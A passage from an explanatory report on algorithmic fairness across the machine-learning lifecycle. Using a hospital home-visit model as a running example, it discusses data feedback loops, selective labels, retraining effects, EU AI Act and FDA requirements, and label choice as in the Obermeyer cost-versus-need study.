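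An update that preserves a gap of 0.3 would qualify, so keeping the same gap does not make a model fair. The method also assumes that the population stays the same while the model changes, the reverse of what Asiaee and Aryan studied. At the hospital, both can change at once. An auditor might approve a replacement because it has the same selection gap of −0.07 as the original model. If it also has the same true and false positive rates, the hard winter would double its gap to −0.14 without any further update. Ajarra and Basu leave continuous monitoring to future work, so the hospital would have to repeat the audit on recent patients.

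## How later phases feed back into earlier ones

The backward arrows in a lifecycle diagram, such as the one by Shome and colleagues, can stand for two things. A team may find a fault and decide to redo earlier work, or the model's decisions may shape the data used to train its successor. The second is called a data feedback loop, and it can run without anyone planning it or knowing about it.

### Deciding how far to go back

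In the hospital example, 30% of each group need a visit, but the model finds 80% of those patients in group A and only 60% in group B. The team should first check whether the gap could be due to chance, because many gaps in small groups are noise, as Ferrara warns. This gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points, so it is worth tracing backwards from the released model.

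| Possible source | Test | Result at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Run the stored test records through the live system | The gap is the same, so the live system is not the cause |
| Cut-off | Compare how well the scores rank patients within each group | They rank group B less well, so a new cut-off would not solve the problem |
| Training | Try other types of model and give group B more weight | The gap remains |
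| Features | Compare each feature between the groups | Many patients in group B have no earlier admissions on file |
| Labels | Phone a random sample of patients | The labels are right |
| Collection | Ask other hospitals about a sample of patients | The missing admissions happened there |

Before paying for a permanent data feed, the team can enter the full histories of the group B patients by hand and rerun the model. If it selects 48 of the 60 patients in need instead of 36, without many more unnecessary visits, the missing histories explain the gap.

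The fault arose in the start-up phase but became visible only in evaluation. The team therefore has to return to data collection and repeat every later stage that used the incomplete histories. A lower cut-off for group B could help in the meantime.

It can be hard to tell whether a team has gone back to an early enough phase, as Amsterdam's experience shows. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city trained it on past investigations and tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with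 a Western one.

The city went back to the training data and reweighed it. On the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, though the gap between full-time parents and others grew. The city then used the model on all incoming applications in a 2023 pilot, and several gaps reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without being much better at finding faulty applications, and the city shelved it that November. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still gives the pre-pilot assessment that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

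Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Chance may have contributed, since the gaps were published without margins of error. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Reweighing does not correct labels, so the city may have needed to go back to labelling.

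Another weakness of labels from past investigations is that they exist only for people a caseworker chose to investigate. Once a model selects the people to investigate, it also determines who gets a label.

### How a gap enters labels that had none

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang and Sjoding, 2022) describes the same problem in medicine. Clinicians decide whom to test, and datasets often record untested patients as negative. If clinicians test one group less often than another at the same risk, more of that group's sick patients are wrongly labeled negative.

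Suppose the hospital no longer checks independently who needed a visit. It records a need only when a visiting nurse confirms it, and enters 0 for everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 800 | 200 |
| Patients who need a visit | 240 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Patients in need whom the model selects | 192 | 36 |
| Positive labels in the next dataset | 192 (24%) | 36 (18%) |

The label gap has gone from 0 to −0.06, and the disparate impact ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.75. A data check would show both figures, but they would be the same if group B were actually healthier. With 1,000 records, the 95% interval for the gap just reaches zero, so a careful team might dismiss the gap as chance.

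Testing the model against these labels is even more misleading. Only selected patients can have a positive label, so the model's measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups, and the 72 patients it missed count as correct decisions. If the next model found the same shares of the recorded cases and no others, the dataset after that would show base rates of 19% and 11%. A real successor would probably also find some unrecorded patients, because their files may resemble those of recorded patients.

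Leaving out the unselected patients does not help. Among the selected patients, 192 of 248 in group A and 36 of 62 in group B needed a visit, so the base rates would appear to be 77% and 58%. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example where everyone the model accepts turns out to be positive. A successor trained only on accepted people would have no negative cases in its training data.

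As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, the hospital can still calculate statistical parity. But the model selects 31% of each group, so that measure shows no problem.

Decisions can also change the outcome itself, as when a visit prevents an illness. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case in which a decision instead helps cause the predicted death. The case involves a model for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors withhold ECMO from anyone below 10%, so the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough to save them, but nobody finds out because none of them receive it.

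### Runaway loops in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known proof that a feedback loop can keep reinforcing itself. It models a city that sends one officer to one of two areas each day, based on the crimes officers have already found. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for one area and black for the other. Each day, the city draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the city adds another ball of the same colour.

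Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to the red area and 11% of visits to the black one. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52% of their days in the black area. Ensign and colleagues prove that the black area's share of patrol days instead approaches 100%, because it gains balls slightly faster and the extra balls bring more visits, which add more balls. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the city can't learn from it that the rates are equal.

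The researchers then simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The area with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100%. By the researchers' formula, adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, would reduce that share to about 60%. The complete runaway therefore depends on data that come only from patrols. However, PredPol, a commercial prediction program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback in their simulations with many reported crimes.

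These results come from a model and simulations, not from the records of a police force that used such a program for years. The researchers also assumed that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every area. They acknowledge that real reporting is uneven, which might make their correction fail.

### Five kinds of loop

Other loops behave differently. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what a decision changes. It then simulates each kind on a platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users in two groups.

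| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People with foreign accents give up on a speech recogniser | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations change someone's opinions | The groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | An initial bias against group 2 disappeared |
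| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayments only from people it accepted | Predictions became accurate quickly for group 1 but much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predicted interest ended up about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2 |

The numbers depend on settings the researchers chose, so they show what can happen, not how large the effects are in practice. The classification is useful because each kind of loop needs a different response. For example, more accurate labels would not bring back people who had stopped using a speech recogniser.

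Several loops can run at once. At the hospital, a model loop determines whose need a nurse can confirm, and successful visits create an outcome loop. If the hospital keeps missing the needs of patients in group B, they might start going to another hospital, which would add a sampling loop.

### Training on a predecessor's labels

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested what happens when each model supplies the labels for the next. They used two sets of digit images, coloured to create artificial groups, and two sets of face images. In the main experiments, every image came from a generator trained on the original images, and every model after the first learned only from its predecessor's labels.

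On the digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps in selection rates and error rates grew, both by about 0.2 in one of the two digit sets. But when the researchers compared each model with its predecessor's labels, accuracy was almost 100% and the equalised-odds gap was almost zero. The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested a model on labels that the model had helped to create.

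The results on faces are weaker evidence of a loop. In one set, accuracy was close to chance from the start because the generator had misrepresented the original pictures. In the other, accuracy at identifying gender fell to chance within ten generations, but from only 57%. Using real images for half of the training data greatly reduced the damage.

### Retraining on patients whom a model has helped

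Hospitals often retrain a model when its accuracy drops. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that retraining can make risk scores wrong if the old scores already influence treatment. Predictions may get worse even if the method of fitting the model improves. The drop in accuracy may also be a good sign, since van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a model that becomes worse after release at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be benefiting them.

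Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to measure the effect of retraining. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each one. Before each retraining, they assumed that doctors had prevented some of the correctly predicted deaths and changed those labels to "survived".

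When doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to find 90% of deaths, the false positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.73. This is a surprisingly large change for so few altered labels, and results varied widely between periods, so the averages over all rounds are more reliable. The false positive rate averaged 0.40 with no prevented deaths, 0.52 when doctors prevented 5% and 0.59 when they prevented 50%.

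One model can also distort another model's training data. In a second simulation, doctors used a model to prevent kidney failure, which also prevented some later deaths. The training data for a new mortality model contained 1,074 deaths. When half of the correct kidney warnings were effective, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the new model's false positive rate rose from 0.37 to 0.46. A team that checks only its own model's past decisions would miss the cause of this increase.

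Vaid and colleagues used real records but simulated the treatment effects. Their study shows that retraining can damage a model, but they did not compare groups of patients, so it does not show whether the damage is greater for some groups.

### Breaking a loop and what it costs

The hospital can break its feedback loop by visiting some randomly chosen patients whom the model passed over, which researchers call exploration. The model selects 310 of 1,000 patients and staff can manage 330 visits, which leaves 20 for exploration. If nurses use all 20 to visit a random sample of the 138 patients in group B whom the model passed over, they can expect to find three or four in need. That would suggest about 24 missed patients in the group, but with a margin of error of about 21, so the hospital would have to combine results from several periods to get a more precise estimate.

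An extra visit does little harm, but a hospital could not ignore a random tenth of its sepsis alerts to see who falls ill. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* proposes trials in which some hospitals or units use a model and others do not. Those without it would also supply outcomes that the model has not influenced. However, such trials are expensive, and some would be unethical. They can also take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

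Ensign and colleagues correct for unequal attention by discarding some of the data. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the city discards the records of 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. In the simulations, patrols then settled near the correct split. The city can do this without changing the prediction program, but the method works only if every area has some chance of a visit. A hospital with a fixed cut-off gives patients below it no chance of being selected, so it needs exploration or another source of labels.

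Phoning a random sample of patients provides such a source and costs less than visiting them. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that bias is more stable when people label a larger share of the training data and when the model's scores match actual rates more closely. In a safety-critical setting, those labels often have to come from specialists.

A team could instead use a second model to fill in the missing labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* examines how that model's errors distort the measured gap between groups. At this hospital, the second model would learn from selected patients and would also lack data on admissions to other hospitals, so it might understate need in group B again.

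The hospital's monitoring log also shows which labels the model may have influenced. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid's team wants health systems to track everyone affected by predictions.

Such a log does not correct the labels by itself. Vaid and colleagues tried adding a feature that marked treated patients and, separately, dropping those patients from the data. These remedies largely restored one overall measure of performance but did not undo the rise in false positives.

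In the hospital example, dropping patients can create a new gap between the groups. Suppose the hospital knows every patient's true need and removes the 310 whom the model selected. In group A, 48 of the remaining 552 patients need a visit, or 9%. In group B, 24 of the remaining 138 do, or 17%. Both groups needed visits at the same rate in the full population, but group B now appears to need them twice as often.

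A more thorough approach is to predict what would happen to each patient with and without treatment. Such a model can account for the effect of earlier treatment when the hospital updates it. It ideally needs data from a randomised trial, because ordinary records may leave out some of the reasons patients received treatment.

### Loops that reduce a gap

Some loops improve the data. In the feature loop that Pagan and colleagues simulated, the platform at first underestimated group 2's interest in the item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations then produced accurate new information about what users liked, which removed the bias. In the outcome loop, the recommendations changed what users clicked on, and the model learned from those altered clicks.

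The hospital could create a helpful feedback loop by having visiting nurses ask patients about admissions to other hospitals and add them to the patients' files. If a patient returned, the model would have a fuller history. But this would help only patients who had already received a visit, so the 24 patients in group B whom the model missed would still have incomplete files unless nurses also visited or phoned some of them at random.

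Retraining can also reduce a gap, though in the veterans' study updates narrowed some gaps and widened others. Wyllie and colleagues tried to reduce unfairness by choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label was about equally common. This worked in three of their four image sets when models learned from their predecessors' labels. It did not help in the fourth, where the image generator produced too few usable faces from most racial groups. In one of the digit sets, the gap in error rates began to grow again after about 15 generations, while the gap in selection rates kept shrinking.

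## What law and safety standards require in each phase

For now, the hospital could skip any of these checks without breaking a rule. The European Union's AI Act will make some of them compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements were postponed in July 2026 and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The US has no comparable federal law, though its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in medical devices.

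### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed as sensitive in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. The hospital's model could qualify under Annex I as a medical device, or under Annex III as a tool that decides who receives an essential public service.

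Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and then sells it or puts it into service. A hospital that builds its own model is therefore a provider. One that buys a model is a deployer and has fewer duties.

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act.

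| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | More organisations may use sensitive data to look for bias |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

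Other systems released before their start date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission may also reduce the duties on medical devices. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there.

The table below sorts the main duties by phase. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces most of the articles behind it.

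| Phase | Duty | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Examine the data for harmful or discriminatory bias and act on it (Article 10) | Fairness and safety check |
| Start-up | Use representative data with as few errors as possible (Article 10) | Fairness and safety check |
| Experimental | Test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Safety check, and a fairness check where discrimination is a risk |
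| Experimental | Write the technical documentation (Article 11) and instructions for users (Article 13) | Record |
| Production | Keep automatic logs (Article 12) | Record |
| Production | Limit biased feedback loops in systems that keep learning (Article 15) | Fairness check |
| Production | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Safety check, with fairness included only indirectly |

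### Start-up phase: examining the data

Article 10 covers training, validation and test data, so the hospital must examine its test set as well as its training records. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, the provider's practices must address where the data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what is missing. The data must also suit the groups of people on whom the system is intended to be used.

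The list also includes a less obvious item, the provider's assumptions about what the data measure. The version of the hospital that enters 0 for every patient no nurse has visited would have to write down that it treats an unvisited patient as one who needed no visit, and a reviewer could spot the fault from that statement alone.

The article does not specify a fairness measure or a limit, so a label gap of −0.10 does not by itself determine whether the data complies. Comparing labels by group would be a sensible part of the examination but hardly enough, because the data must also be as free of errors as possible. Phoning a sample of patients would be much better evidence that the hospital had tried to meet that requirement.

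### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare groups, the hospital has to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and that systems that are not high-risk can still prevent people from getting public services.

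The permission is an exception, and it applies only if the organisation meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
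- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

Organisations can rely on the extension only if they are also looking for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The extension doesn't require organisations to look for such bias.

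The permission already applies, more than a year before the duties it supports, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to prepare. A hospital that lacks data on ethnicity could start collecting it now for this purpose, if it meets the conditions.

Two of the conditions make continuous monitoring harder. Fairness can drift after a correction, but by then the hospital must have deleted the sensitive records it used. It could probably keep totals, such as 48 selections among 200 patients, since these identify nobody unless a group is tiny. The ban on sharing creates a similar problem for a hospital that buys its model, because the vendor is not allowed to receive the patients' ethnicity. As a deployer, the hospital can now calculate the rates itself and send the vendor only those. The ban would be a greater obstacle for an outside auditor who needs individual records.

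It is also unclear whether Article 4a covers separate cut-offs for ethnic groups. That method requires knowing every new patient's ethnic group for as long as the model is in use, but the deletion rule seems to be written for corrections that end.

### Experimental phase: testing before release

Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand. This stops a provider from picking a fairness measure after seeing the results, but the provider still chooses the measures, and the article does not require, for example, a comparison of true positive rates. The provider must also consider the risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

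The instructions for users must state the system's accuracy, but they need to give its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The hospital model has an overall accuracy of 85%, yet it misses twice as large a share of the patients in need in group B as in group A. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would not know about this difference.

The Act is more explicit about bias in the data than about bias in a trained model's predictions, although most developers give priority to the latter.

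### Production phase: feedback loops and monitoring

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hospital example has this loop, because the model's outputs determine whose need a nurse can confirm.

The wording best fits a system that updates itself. A hospital that retrains its model by hand once a year could argue that the model doesn't continue to learn, although the loop would be just as harmful. Article 10 closes much of this gap because it requires the training data to be examined for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Neither article prescribes a remedy, but one would be to visit a random sample of the patients the model passed over.

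For monitoring, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks, and to include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The data may come from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purposes include learning from use and correcting problems in time. The article sets no interval between checks and no alert level. The amendment also replaced a binding template for the plan with guidance and a voluntary template, which the legislators thought would let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

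Article 72 doesn't mention fairness. It covers bias only by requiring the provider to check whether the system still meets Articles 8 to 15. Suppose a hard winter again doubles the gap in selection rates. One provider might conclude that its training data no longer represent current patients, while another might argue that Article 10 concerns the data as they were when it built the model. Article 9 gives firmer grounds for acting, because it requires providers to use monitoring data to look for new risks to health and fundamental rights.

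Police forces don't have to supply sensitive operational data for this monitoring, so a provider of predictive-policing software may lack the evidence to spot a runaway feedback loop.

Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, as legislators did not postpone it. It has little practical effect yet because the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements start later.

### Medical devices in the United States

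A manufacturer that retrains a medical AI model may need the FDA's permission again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for updates that the manufacturer can foresee. As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes it, the plan has three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, validating and introducing them
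3. an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. This applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market. A change outside the plan can still require a new application.

Suppose a company sells the follow-up model to many hospitals and plans to retrain it every year on recent records. Its plan could allow the release of a new version only if overall accuracy doesn't fall. The new version might then find more patients in group A and fewer in group B, and the company could release it without asking the FDA. If the plan also required the true positive rate not to fall in either group, the same update would fail. A fairness check therefore fits naturally in the plan's validation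 method, and the company has to include it before it knows the results of any update.

The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe any changes that the provider had already determined at the initial conformity assessment. This assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The FDA's documents differ in status.

| Document | Date | Status in late 2026 |
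|---|---|---|
| Guidance on change control plans | August 2025 | Final |
| Guidance on the whole lifecycle of AI devices | January 2025 | Apparently still a draft |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | August 2026 | Request for comments |

The first is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like other FDA guidance, it contains recommendations and is not itself binding law.

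The lifecycle guidance is broader and covers design, development and use. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that it emphasizes reducing bias and monitoring devices after sale, which would make it the closest American counterpart to Articles 10 and 72. But the Federal Register notice (2025) described the draft as "not final nor is it for implementation at this time". The FDA then put the final version on the lower-priority half of its agenda for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency again named AI guidance among its priorities for the coming year. For now, a manufacturer can treat the draft as a sign of what the FDA wants, but not as settled policy.

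In its discussion paper, which is at an even earlier stage, the FDA (2026) asks for views on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI.

Buyers and researchers also depend on what developers publish. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* (Akhmad, Slob and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 standards for reporting on health-care AI, most of them from medical journals, and combines them into one list of 134 questions. Of the questions, 25 concern collecting and processing data and 18 concern operation and monitoring. Most of the monitoring questions came from technical papers, although only three of the 25 standards were technical. A developer who followed a typical medical standard could therefore describe the data in detail and leave out what happens after release.

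That list has no separate phase for fairness, which appears among 29 general statements alongside topics such as explainability. These standards call for a record, so a developer can comply by reporting a large fairness gap, or perhaps by reporting that no one checked for one.

### Cars, aircraft and machines

The duties in Articles 10, 15 and 72 don't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector. Road vehicles and civil aviation are in Section B of Annex I. For that section, the Act leaves nearly all requirements to each sector's own laws, which will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15.

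Under the amended rules, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in aviation. Those requirements include data quality and examination for bias, but not the Article 72 duty to monitor systems in service, which therefore has to come from aviation law. The rules are stricter for machinery, which the amendment moved to Section B. The Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect both the data rules and the monitoring duty, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

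Until a sector adopts such rules, fairness between groups of road users depends largely on how engineers define safety. A detector that misses children more often than adults has a safety failure, even if no one calls it discrimination. A method such as AMLAS can address this failure by requiring complete and balanced data, provided the team lists children among the cases to cover. If vehicle law adopted Article 9's instruction to consider people under 18, teams would be less likely to overlook them.

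EU countries may also allow road tests of such systems to check them against Articles 8 to 15. A country that does so must adopt a framework that protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it could use that framework to ask for results by age group.

### The dispute over the delay

The amendment gave providers 16 more months for Annex III uses and 12 more for Annex I products. Its main justification is that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still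 in development.

Without standards, a provider can't know whether an assessor will accept its method of examining bias. Many countries were also late to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs needlessly. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to its press release, *AI Act* (2026), the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

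Some critics think the amendment did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed these demands. On this view, providers will face the same excessive duties in 2027 and 2028.

The case against the delay is that the people these systems assess in the meantime have to rely on discrimination and data protection law, and a rejected loan applicant can seldom tell whether a model treats a whole group worse. The duty to examine the data would require the provider, who has the records, to check for this.

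Missing standards are a good reason to postpone formal assessments, but a weaker one to postpone checking for bias. The hospital can already count its labels by group, phone a sample of patients and write down its assumptions. A standard might settle which gap between groups is acceptable, though fairness measures conflict and no single limit suits every use. The legislators could have kept a basic duty to look for bias and document the result, and delayed only the criteria for passing. Small providers would still have spent time and money on this, and some would have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

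The exemption for older systems worsens the effects of the delay. If a company releases an Annex III system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. Old models can stay in use for years, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, so a provider that finds a serious gap between groups may have a reason not to redesign the system.

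## What the three phases leave out

Before the hospital collects any data, it decides to let a model choose patients for visits and to use "needed a visit" as the label. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls this step problem formulation. It covers what to predict, which inputs to use, and the "prediction universe", the cases to which the model will apply. A mistake made in this step can pass every fairness check in the three phases.

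### Choosing what to predict

Few goals come with an obvious label. A lender that wants to avoid defaults has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out. An employer filling a sales job might use annual sales as the label.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) explains how the choice of target can disadvantage a group even if the team makes no later mistakes. The target may be correlated with a protected attribute, even though another target would serve the employer just as well and exclude fewer people. A target may also be easier to predict for one group than for another, so the model makes more errors about the second group.

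The hospital's label involves such a choice. The hospital wants to prevent illness, so it should arguably select the patients whom a visit would help most, who are not always those most likely to fall ill. In an earlier example, visits prevented half of the illnesses in group A but only a quarter in group B. If the hospital selected patients by predicted benefit, it would therefore send more visits to group A. But if visits help group B less because nurses spend less time with its patients, changing the label will not fix the problem, and the hospital should lengthen those visits.

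### Software that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply software of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the software's scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

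The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Cost is a convenient substitute for need, because sick people generally cost more and insurers already record costs. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. At the score where selection became automatic, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

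The usual checks would have missed this because the software did not use race and predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of the top 3%, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients, a disparate impact ratio that suggests it favoured them. Checking the labels before training would have given the same impression, since average costs were $8,442 for Black patients and $7,540 for White patients. The software selected too few Black patients only relative to how ill they were, and a team that treats cost as the true label has no measure of illness to compare with.

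To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could achieve this, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the software was meant to predict.

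Another of their experiments gives a more realistic figure. They trained new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the top 3% again. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The group chosen by predicted conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost, so predicting conditions is less useful to anyone whose main aim is to control spending.

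Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and the difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

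### The limits of a better label

Recorded illness is a better target than cost, but it also depends on access to care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Its scores underestimated the actual risk of having the disease for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the same happens with other illnesses, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 chronic illnesses understates the real one. Blood tests are less affected by this problem, but only patients who are tested have results.

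When only a poor label is available, giving the model less information may help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the data from the cost study to train simple and complex models to predict cost. It tested how well they identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out features could improve both accuracy and equity. This appears to conflict with Zhang and Harman's finding that more features make models fairer. A likely explanation is that extra features help a model predict its label, which is useful only if the label is good.

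A team can also compare several labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method based on how readily a model can learn each label for each group. In a test on the cost problem, AEquity needed only 1,024 patient records to identify the least biased of three labels. But someone must first suspect that the original label is biased and collect an alternative.

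### How much research covers problem definition

Fairness researchers in software engineering have paid little attention to problem definition. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies by development stage, and a study could count towards several stages. Six addressed problem definition, 25 data collection and preparation, 31 model development, 28 evaluation, and 34 monitoring and retraining.

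The figure for monitoring is misleadingly high. Of those 34 studies, 30 also appear under testing in the paper's second classification, which follows the stages of ordinary software development. Only 11 of the 95 studies appear under deployment or maintenance in that classification. Many of the "monitoring" studies therefore seem to test finished models without tracking them in use.

The figure for problem definition may be too low, because the search covered only computer science and required the words "software" and "fairness". The abstract of the cost study, for example, contains neither word. The imbalance is still plausible given the datasets researchers use. The Adult income data appear in 48 of the 95 studies and the German credit data in 37. Both datasets come with a label, so researchers who use them don't have to decide what to predict.

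### Other ways to divide the work

Ashmore and colleagues divide development into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. They make verification a separate stage, whereas the Delft division puts training and evaluation in the same phase. The Delft grouping matches how developers work, but makes it easy to forget that the people who tuned a model are poorly placed to judge it. The four stages don't cover problem definition any better, because they take the system's requirements as given, so the US software could pass verification if the requirement were to predict cost.

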